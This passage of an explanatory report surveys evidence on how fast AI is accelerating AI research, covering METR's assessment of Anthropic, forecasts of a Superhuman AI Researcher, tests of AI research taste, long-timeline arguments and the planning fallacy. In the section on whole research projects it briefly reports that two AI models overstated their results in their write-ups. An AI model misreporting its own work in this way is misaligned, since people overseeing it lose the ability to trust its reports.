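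When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. The scores of unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

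METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

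Outsiders can check little of this. The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that they cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are also missing.

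Those omissions matter a great deal for the feedback loop, because whether r is high enough depends on bottlenecks and diminishing returns. Mowshowitz summarises METR as having seen none strong enough to stop progress from accelerating further, but readers have to take METR's word for it. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure.

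METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that METR misreported what it saw, and its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

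Cotra reports that Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Under the company's policy, the threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

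### Why AI must speed up researchers by more than 1.7 times

Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI has sped up overall progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. Scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that increase is 0.72. Adding this to the earlier rate of 1 gives 1.72.

A 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress requires a much larger increase in the speed of researchers. Cotra explains why in two steps, starting from a full doubling of progress:

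- Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and the other is more computing power for training. If the growth of training compute hasn't changed, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's estimate, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
- Labour is only one input to better algorithms, and the other is computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9.

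The same calculation can start from 1.7. If algorithms contributed between half and two-thirds of earlier progress, they would now have to improve 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast. Squaring those figures gives a labour speed-up of about four to six times.

Cotra thinks the true figure is higher still. After months of faster progress, researchers have also used up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did. Cotra roughly estimates that sustaining a doubled pace would require researchers to work ten times as fast, as if each lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since they would have to coordinate and many research steps have to happen in order.

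Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. This agreement is weak support because such self-reports have a poor record. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that previous research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. When a later survey gave an average of 4 times, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the question was and how long people had spent answering it. According to Lifland and colleagues, Greenblatt at one point privately estimated the speed-up to research labour at 1.7 times.

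The calculation also assumes that Anthropic didn't give its researchers extra chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did, because once AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. On Greenblatt's formula, labour would have to speed up 5.3 times to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast on its own. If researchers also had twice the computing power the old trend would have given them, a threefold speed-up would be enough.

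Tadepalli estimates that counting this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. AI would then account for a speed-up of less than about 1.45 times, instead of 1.7. This doesn't conflict with METR's finding about training compute, since compute for experiments is budgeted separately. But relying on extra compute would make the loop more fragile, because Anthropic could keep accelerating only while it could keep buying chips.

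### When would a Superhuman AI Researcher arrive?

A 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the project's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026. That speed-up was also five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Within five days of METR's publication, Lifland and colleagues had used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

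| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation, as charted by Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much research speed-up each extra point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
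| Use a toy model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software-only explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line forecast of research taste assumes only that Anthropic keeps up its new pace for most of a year, not that progress accelerates further. The forecasts from staff reports and automation levels also leave out any further speed-up from AI, so they could be too late. However, if staff exaggerated in their reports, that would make the forecast based on them too early.

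Most of the six methods use data from Anthropic, and METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the forecasters. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several of these dates would move later together.

The February date is the weakest. To get it, the forecasters ran their model many times and discarded every simulated future in which AI wasn't yet speeding up progress enough. The few runs they kept were unusual. By September 2026, AI in those runs had typically become as good as a median researcher at choosing experiments. If something outside the model caused the speed-up, those runs could be a poor guide to what comes next. When the forecasters also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later. They looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

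Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation of METR's result implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

### Can AI choose good experiments?

Most of the dates in the table require AI to develop much better research taste within months. Researchers tested this in 2026, and the results depended on how open-ended the work was.

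*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports the most favourable result. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or training a small language model. The tested AI model proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the model then chose the next experiment. The coding agent was always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill couldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and up to 120 hours of elapsed time.

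Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts used the same coding agent under the same limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the baseline. If a model reached the expert's score in 20 chip-hours when the expert had needed 40, its compute multiplier was 2.

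Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Project's model, assuming the trend would continue, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They published before METR's assessment, so their result is a partly separate reason to expect acceleration.

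But measured by the quality of their best solutions, regardless of the chips used, models have improved at a constant rate since 2023, doubling about every 14.6 months. A model's multiplier depends on how soon it matches the expert's score, so going far beyond that score doesn't raise it. AI seems to have become much faster at reaching a good answer without a similar speedup in how quickly its final answers improve.

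The tasks also suit AI because they have a fixed problem, a numerical score and quick feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn include choosing which problems to solve in their definition of research taste, but their test doesn't measure this. A doubled multiplier means that experiments run one after another on the same chip take half the time, which may not translate directly to a company running thousands of experiments at once.

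### Tests of whole research projects

AI has done worse when researchers gave it a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026, Epoch AI) describes a test in which AI agents had to invent a new training method. The standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. The agents hadn't seen the paper that introduced it, and could use thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for experiments.

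GPT-5.6 Sol made the best attempt, achieving 15% of the human method's improvement, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but didn't fully solve the task. Matching the human method is a demanding standard, because a published method is one that worked and its inventors may have tried many that didn't. The test also covers only one invention, so it can't measure how often AI would succeed with others.

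In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new tabular data differs from a model's training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credit for chips. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then scored the results from 1 to 6, as conference reviewers would.

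The reviewers gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections, though they found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own and thought a few minor findings were interesting. The agents had handled all the engineering, including debugging machines, running hundreds of experiments and compiling finished papers. Of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed in advance, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

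The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. Neither used even half of its budget for model calls. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for the same faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with it.

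If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers, and this weakness might not last. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. A test by Anthropic gives some reason to doubt it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had already judged. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

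Two projects and one invention are a small sample, and the reviewers in the Kirgis study knew that AI had written the papers. The agents were also weaker than Opus 5.5, let alone the unreleased models that METR heard about at Anthropic. If research taste is doubling every three months, a July result can be well out of date by December.

Still, these failures are consistent with METR's account of Anthropic, where AI helps people a great deal but can't yet do the most important parts of model training alone. This division of labour limits how much faster AI can make researchers. If the work that only people can do used to take 10% of their time, even instant help with everything else couldn't make them more than ten times as fast. Cotra's tenfold estimate can therefore be right only if such work was a small part of the job or AI speeds it up too. If neither is true, extra chips probably explain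 more of Anthropic's acceleration, as Tadepalli argues.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress comes from open-ended research and how much from improving well-defined scores. If most of it comes from improving scores, a company might come to prefer AI researchers to human ones while the AIs are still poor at choosing problems, and the 2027 dates are plausible. If companies regularly need new ideas like the one in Epoch's test, AI has to improve at a skill for which there is still no good measure of progress.

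## Why do other forecasters expect it to take decades?

Forecasters with long timelines expect AI to lack several skills for many years, including choosing good research problems. Most of them accept that AI will keep improving and earn a lot of money. They doubt that the skills it is gaining are enough to replace human workers, or that the economy can change as fast as short timelines imply.

Ege Erdil has made this case in the most detail. In early 2025 he moved his median date for the automation of all remote work to about 2055. Within a few months he moved it to 2045, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten years. He takes the technology seriously enough that he later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. But his 2025 forecasts predate METR's 2026 measurements. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the forecasts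 of well-known researchers, and everyone on the chart who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date.

### Learning unfamiliar work

In the 2023 conversation that Habryka hosted, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra both doubted that AI would soon learn unfamiliar things as efficiently as people do. Humans evolved to hunt on the savannah, and with the same kind of brain they now build rockets and run companies. Cotra thought language models had nothing like this flexibility. In early demonstrations, GPT-3 was given a few English sentences with their French translations and then translated another. It had already learned both languages, so the examples only showed it which task to do.

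Erdil thought AI's weakness at handling things outside its training data would block automation. Most jobs regularly involve things that no training data covers, such as a company's own badly documented database or a client who changes the brief halfway through. He expected the systems of the early 2030s to be very good at some things and to fail bizarrely at others, and cited reports that GPT-4 couldn't play tic-tac-toe as a small example. If every job includes a few tasks that AI fails at, employers will still need people to do them. AI progress would also still depend on human researchers, because he expected models to lose coherence over long chains of thought and to have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising.

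Cotra accepted the weakness but thought developers could get round it. A grizzly bear could never learn to program, but it is born with instincts for catching salmon. Developers could give AI comparable instincts for machine-learning engineering by training it directly on that work. Training on text also gives a model much of the knowledge accumulated in human disciplines, and the model can write down lessons from its mistakes and look them up later. Such a system would be narrower than a person but could still speed up AI research, which would help with the remaining gaps. She still gave a 15% chance that progress would be as slow as Erdil expected, or slower.

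Erdil thought AI would need to learn flexibly before it could replace researchers, while Cotra thought it could replace them without that ability. They discussed a test in which an AI trained on platform games and visual novels is given a first-person shooter. If it played decently after an hour's practice, Erdil would move substantially towards shorter timelines.

Software engineering has since gone much as Cotra expected. She wrote in early 2025 that AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had predicted, and that her timelines had shortened substantially. The Redwood Research researcher who also shortened his forecast in 2026 saw especially fast progress on huge software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, which is the work that direct training suits best. He expected AI to succeed at half of such tasks by the end of the year, even ones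 that would take a person years.

Erdil's expectation about research judgement has held up better. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 failed because of poor judgement rather than poor engineering. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) cites findings that, in the spring, AI also still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. But the same article cites METR's evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. A very low score is therefore a poor guide to how long the gap will last.

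### Missing ideas

More training and more chips should gradually produce flexible learning if it is mainly an engineering problem. But it may require an idea that nobody has had yet, and forecasters can't use trends in computing power to predict when someone will have that idea.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, argues that several ideas needed for general intelligence are missing, and still did in 2025. Models learn from text that records the results of human thought, so they can reproduce many of those results without the process that first produced them. Passing an exam on existing knowledge is therefore weak evidence that a system could have created that knowledge. On this view, rising test scores give little reason for confidence that general intelligence is close. The argument supports a wide range of dates more than a late date, since someone could find the missing ideas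 next year.

A 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found that AI systems cannot learn continuously, struggle with long-term planning and lack a structured memory of past events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scenario in which developers fail to overcome such limits. In that scenario, AI in 2030 is a useful assistant that can browse the web and correct its own errors on longer tasks, but it can't robustly learn new skills. Investors see lower returns and become less willing to pay for larger training runs, which slows progress further.

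The best evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view comes from mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Mathematicians consider these problems among the most important in their field. In November 2026 AI produced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. No existing text contained that proof, so AI can evidently do more than rearrange what people have written.

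However, a computer can check a proof, so mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well. The mathematical results therefore don't show whether AI can find new ideas where feedback is slow. Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a training method suggests that it is still much weaker there. But human researchers are also looking for the missing ideas, with far more money and far more help from AI than they had in 2023. Since then, they have found at least one important method, the one behind the reasoning models of 2024, which came with a clear acceleration in test scores.

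### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could do well at intelligence tests and draughts but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This pattern, in which the things people find easy are hardest to automate, became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent.

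Erdil cites differences in human ability as evidence for this. A chess grandmaster will beat a club beginner every time, but the two walk across a room about equally well. When people are nearly equal at a skill, evolution has probably optimised it heavily, which makes it harder for engineers to match.

Remote work doesn't require a body, so the classic form of the paradox doesn't apply to it, but Erdil extends the idea to everyday planning and common sense. In early 2025 he pointed to a puzzle in which a password is hidden in one of ten files. Finding it earns $3, but opening each file costs $1. Anyone who keeps looking until they find the password will spend more than $5 on average, so the sensible choice is not to play. Models that could solve advanced mathematics problems still opened the files.

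Erdil's colleague at the time, Matthew Barnett, replied that AI had mastered games, then language, then mathematics, and that planning might be next once developers applied enough reinforcement learning to it. Erdil answered that computing power for training had grown about a billionfold over the previous decade. He said developers might increase it another thousandfold by 2030, which could be enough for only one more such breakthrough, and that breakthrough might not be in planning.

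Since then, METR's time horizon for software tasks has reached about 12 hours. A model that couldn't follow a plan or notice its mistakes would not finish a 12-hour task, so Barnett seems to have been closer to the truth about work on a computer. The paradox is still a better argument about physical work than about computer work. Jobs that can be done from home account for 46% of US wages, so more than half of wages go to jobs that AI couldn't do without robots.

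Erdil also concludes that AI might need about as much computing power as the human brain to do the last tasks to be automated, if its speed advantage over people keeps shrinking as tasks become more like ordinary work. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation. In 2025 they were less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching and writing a report.

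Erdil estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, which makes about 8 × 10^24 for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21, equivalent to four million people. He calculates that capacity will reach 10^26 in 20 years, about ten times the human total, if prices keep falling at their recent rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on chips. This is one of his main reasons for choosing 2045.

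The date when AI computing capacity would match all human brains depends heavily on how fast capacity grows. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold had been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, capacity would match all human brains around 2033. Chips don't become cheaper nearly that quickly, so spending would have to rise enormously. But AI could replace remote workers without matching all of humanity, and replacing the few thousand people who do frontier AI research would take far less capacity. Estimates of the brain's computing power also differ by several orders of magnitude, so a forecast based on them could be much too early or much too late.

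### Extrapolating revenue

Erdil agrees that forecasters should extend trends, but questions which trends they should use. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI could take over. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) says it is fundamentally flawed to try to measure this with ever more complex benchmarks. Its example is OpenAI's GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks that took hundreds of experts to build.

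Erdil instead estimates when AI revenue would match the wages paid for work that can be done remotely. US workers receive about 60% of national income, and 46% of wages go to jobs that people could do from home, so those jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, but most other countries have fewer jobs of this kind, so he puts the global figure at $20 trillion. He uses Nvidia's revenue to track AI revenue because the company publishes quarterly accounts and supplies most of the industry.

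The next table compares his 2025 extrapolations with the one from time horizons.

| Quantity | If it continues like this | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon | Doubles every four months until it reaches a working year | 2029 |
| Nvidia's revenue | Grows exponentially to $20 trillion a year | 2032 or 2033 |
| Computing power of AI chips | Reaches ten times that of all human brains, at $10 trillion a year | About 2045 |
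| Labour's share of the US economy | Keeps changing at its past rate | In a century or more |
| Nvidia's revenue | Rises in a straight line, as it did from early 2023 | In centuries |

The first row is about the ability to do software tasks, and the others are about AI's role in the whole economy, so the dates could all be correct. But someone who wants to know when AI will do most remote work has to choose between them, and that choice affects the answer more than any measurement error does.

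Erdil thinks that the straight line is far too pessimistic, but that the exponential is too optimistic because fast-growing industries usually slow down. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s. Adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000. He therefore prefers a curve whose growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling.

In 2025, Nvidia needed about seven more doublings, at roughly one a year. If growth doesn't slow, they take seven years. If the growth rate falls by 10% at each doubling, they take 10 years; at 20% they take 15, and at 30% they take 26. These figures don't support Erdil's claim that any allowance for a slowdown would lead to a timeline of several decades. The long forecast depends on a sharp slowdown, and the internet boom is only one precedent for it.

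AI companies' revenue has grown faster than Erdil expected in 2023, when he imagined that a leading one might earn about $30 billion a year by 2033. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI was earning at an annual rate of about $50 billion (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, Fortune, December 2026). If that rate tripled every year, it would reach $20 trillion in mid-2032, and if it doubled every year, in mid-2035. But it had hardly changed in two months, which could be the start of the slowdown Erdil predicts, though that is too short a period to tell.

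Revenue is also an imperfect measure of AI's ability. Nvidia's sales show how much companies are spending on AI in the hope of a return, which may be much more or much less than the value of the work AI does. Competition between developers can also keep revenue low. If AI did $100 worth of work for $1, it would add only $1 to revenue, so AI could take over all remote work without earning $20 trillion.

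A company could also automate its own research long before its customers bought much automation. Erdil thinks this is unlikely to speed up progress greatly, because research jobs are messy and experiments need chips. He also says that many important improvements work only in very large models, where they are expensive to test. In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the supply of chips no more than doubled. METR's later estimate for Anthropic, a doubling of overall progress, is far short of that, but it is a reason to take the possibility more seriously than he did.

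### How quickly do people use AI?

Once AI can do a job, an employer still has to decide to use it. In the 2023 conversation, Erdil expected that even if companies could run perfect digital copies of a productive person, the copies would take a few years to transform the economy, and possibly a decade, because people wouldn't start using them immediately.

In late 2026 most businesses were still at an early stage of adopting AI. A quarter of US businesses used it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16% of US employees used it at work every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as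 before. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour outside farming had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

LEAP's experts expect AI use to grow steadily. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert predicted AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. People would still do most of the work, with or without AI's help.

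These figures are strong evidence that AI won't transform the economy in the next year or two. They are much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do the work, since a company that barely uses today's models may still buy a much better one.

Kokotajlo also expects AI companies to be an exception. He admitted in 2023 that he had been wrong about how quickly companies would turn promising systems into useful products, but he attributed much of the delay to making products for the public. A company can use a rough tool internally much sooner, and a good enough AI could do much of the tedious engineering itself. Programmers have adopted AI faster than most other workers.

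Slow adoption is still some evidence about ability, as Cotra explained in early 2025. She had expected an AI assistant that could book flights and do simple shopping to arrive before AI could do coding tasks of an hour or more. Instead, the coding ability came first, and she was still getting almost no use from AI agents. A good assistant would have been a reason to expect very powerful AI sooner, so the lack of one was a reason to expect it later. That reason is stronger if useful products should appear long before very powerful AI. Kokotajlo had expected good assistants only a year or two beforehand, so their absence in 2024 hardly affected his forecast.

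### Distrust of extreme conclusions

Some of Erdil's caution would apply to any forecast of very rapid change. One question in 2023 was when humanity would use a thousand times as much energy as it did then. He said one could tell a compelling story either for or against this happening within 20 years, and he found it hard to judge how much either story should persuade him. He compared his approach to that of a gambler who bets less than their own calculation recommends because the calculation may be wrong.

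Some forecasters estimate an upper limit on the computing power needed for AGI from the amount evolution would have needed to produce humans. In his own work, Erdil had thought this method sound until he realised that it left out a selection effect. Intelligent beings can only look back on an evolutionary history that produced intelligence, however unlikely that was. The correction made little difference, but he had overlooked it completely. He saw no reason to trust his reasoning about AI as much as Cotra and Kokotajlo trusted theirs.

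In 2023, Erdil described an undramatic "median world", a future typical of his expectations. Training runs would grow for another five to ten years, to between 10^28 and 10^30 operations, and then run into limits on the supply of chips and power. Software would keep improving, but more slowly. AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years. After ten years, the AI industry would resemble today's technology industry, which is valuable but has not transformed the economy. Engineers would then gradually fix the remaining faults until AI was better than people at everything.

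Kokotajlo asked why this last stage should take 30 years rather than 3 or 300. Erdil replied that he was relying on intuition to give the odds at which he would bet. He gave a one-in-three chance that full automation of remote work would take more than 75 years, and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

Intuition is a weak basis for a particular date, but the warning about overlooked problems doesn't depend on the date. Forecasters can also overlook things that speed progress up. Erdil moved his median earlier after AI's mathematical ability and revenue grew faster than he had expected. In early 2025 he said he hadn't moved it further because models' ability to act independently and keep track of long tasks was improving only as fast as he had predicted. METR has since measured rapid growth in those abilities. Todd found that superforecasters, who tend to be wary of dramatic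 predictions, were among those who most underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026.

A similar caution seems to explain some of the LEAP experts' late dates. On average they expected 28% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been "slow", with AI not much better than in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked in spring 2026 when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours while the survey was open. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would pass eight hours in autumn 2026.

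So the typical expert was predicting a sharp slowdown in the trend that short timelines rely on. The panel may have good reasons to expect one, such as a shortage of chips or of tasks that a computer can check. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

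## What is the planning fallacy, and whose predictions does it distort?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. It differs from ordinary optimism because the person's general beliefs are realistic, and only the forecast for the next project is too hopeful. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) gives the example of academics who take home a full briefcase on Fridays, intending to finish everything in it, although they have never got past the first job or two on earlier weekends. In a class that Buehler and his colleagues surveyed, students said they had finished about two-thirds of their past projects later than they expected.

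### The inside and outside views

Kahneman and Tversky traced the mistake to the information people use. Someone who takes the inside view works out the steps of a task and estimates how long they will take. The outside view instead uses how long similar tasks took and assumes this one will take about as long. Most people take the inside view by default, and their plans rarely allow for interruptions such as illness or more urgent work.

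Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, retells Kahneman's story about a team of academics and teachers who were writing a new high-school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how many months the project still needed, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

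The expert had known the record but hadn't applied it to the team's own project. Still, this is one story, and Kahneman presumably tells it because the outside view turned out to be right. Experiments give better evidence of how common the mistake is.

### What students predicted and how long they took

For their first study, Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were finishing their honours theses. Each student predicted when they would submit, and also when they would submit if everything went as well or as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

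On average, the students expected to take 33.9 days and took 55.5, which is 64% longer. These averages cover only 33 of the 37 students. The other four still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true delay was greater. Only 29.7% of the 37 finished by their best estimate. Nearly all of them should have met their worst-case predictions, which averaged 48.6 days, but slightly fewer than half did.

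Students who expected to take longer still usually did, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. The estimates were therefore a useful guide to which students would finish first, but not to when the last thesis would arrive.

The second study tested whether the students had wanted to impress the researchers, or had reported hopes rather than beliefs. Another 104 students each named a piece of academic work and a personal task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. Those who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the others. On average the students were 74% certain of finishing the academic work on time, and 37% of them did.

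The table gives the results of these two studies and of two later ones from the same paper.

| Task | Predicted | Actual | Actual time divided by predicted | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 1.6 | 29.7% |
| Academic work planned for the coming week | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 1.8 | 37.1% |
| Personal tasks planned for the coming week | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 1.8 | 42.5% |
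| School project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 days | 7.1 days | 1.2 | 43.6% |
| One-hour computer assignment | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.2 | 29.3% |

The size of the error varies a lot, so there is no standard percentage by which people underestimate. Deadlines probably explain some of the variation. In the second study, students with a deadline 12.9 days away expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0, so most still handed the work in on time. A project without a deadline, such as the honours thesis, can run on for much longer.

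### Why past delays don't change the plan

Buehler and his colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while estimating when they would finish a school project. In the 67 recordings that were clear enough to analyse, an average of 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the project and 3% were about problems that might arise. Only 7% were about the student's own past projects, mostly successes.

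The same students could easily remember finishing a project late. But they blamed temporary circumstances specific to that project, more than they did when explaining a friend's lateness. If a visit from relatives ruined last weekend's plans, that delay seems irrelevant to a weekend when nobody is visiting. Each explanation may well be true, but something else usually goes wrong next time.

The fourth study tested whether thinking about the past would remove the bias. Buehler and his colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. The computer recorded when each student finished. One group only predicted a date. A second group first recalled when they usually finished similar work, which was about a day before the deadline. A third group also recalled this, then worked out the date they would finish if they followed their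 usual pattern, and described how that might happen.

Recalling the past made little difference by itself. The second group predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3, so they were almost as optimistic as the students who only predicted a date. The third group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% finished within the time they had predicted. People therefore seem to use their past experience only after they connect it to the present task.

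However, the third group's individual predictions were no more accurate, missing by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for the group that simply predicted a date. Some students had become too pessimistic, which balanced those who were still too optimistic. If all the students had relied entirely on their usual habit of finishing a day before the deadline, they would have predicted about nine days, which is further from the truth than their original optimistic predictions. Correcting for a known bias can make the average right without making individual predictions more accurate, and too large a correction creates a new bias.

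Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to help much either. In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) found in two studies that people thought they had finished past projects slightly later than predicted, but this didn't make their next prediction less optimistic. In four further studies, Friesdorf had people compare a personal project, step by step, with their record on similar ones, which reduced the bias in three of the studies.

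Other remedies change how people plan. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, report that breaking a task into smaller steps and asking people to think about obstacles have each worked in some experiments and failed in others. A more detailed plan can even increase the optimism, perhaps because it makes success easier to imagine. In their four experiments, people who planned backwards from the finish predicted later completion dates than those who planned forwards, though only the fourth experiment compared the predictions with actual completion dates.

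### Working time and finishing time

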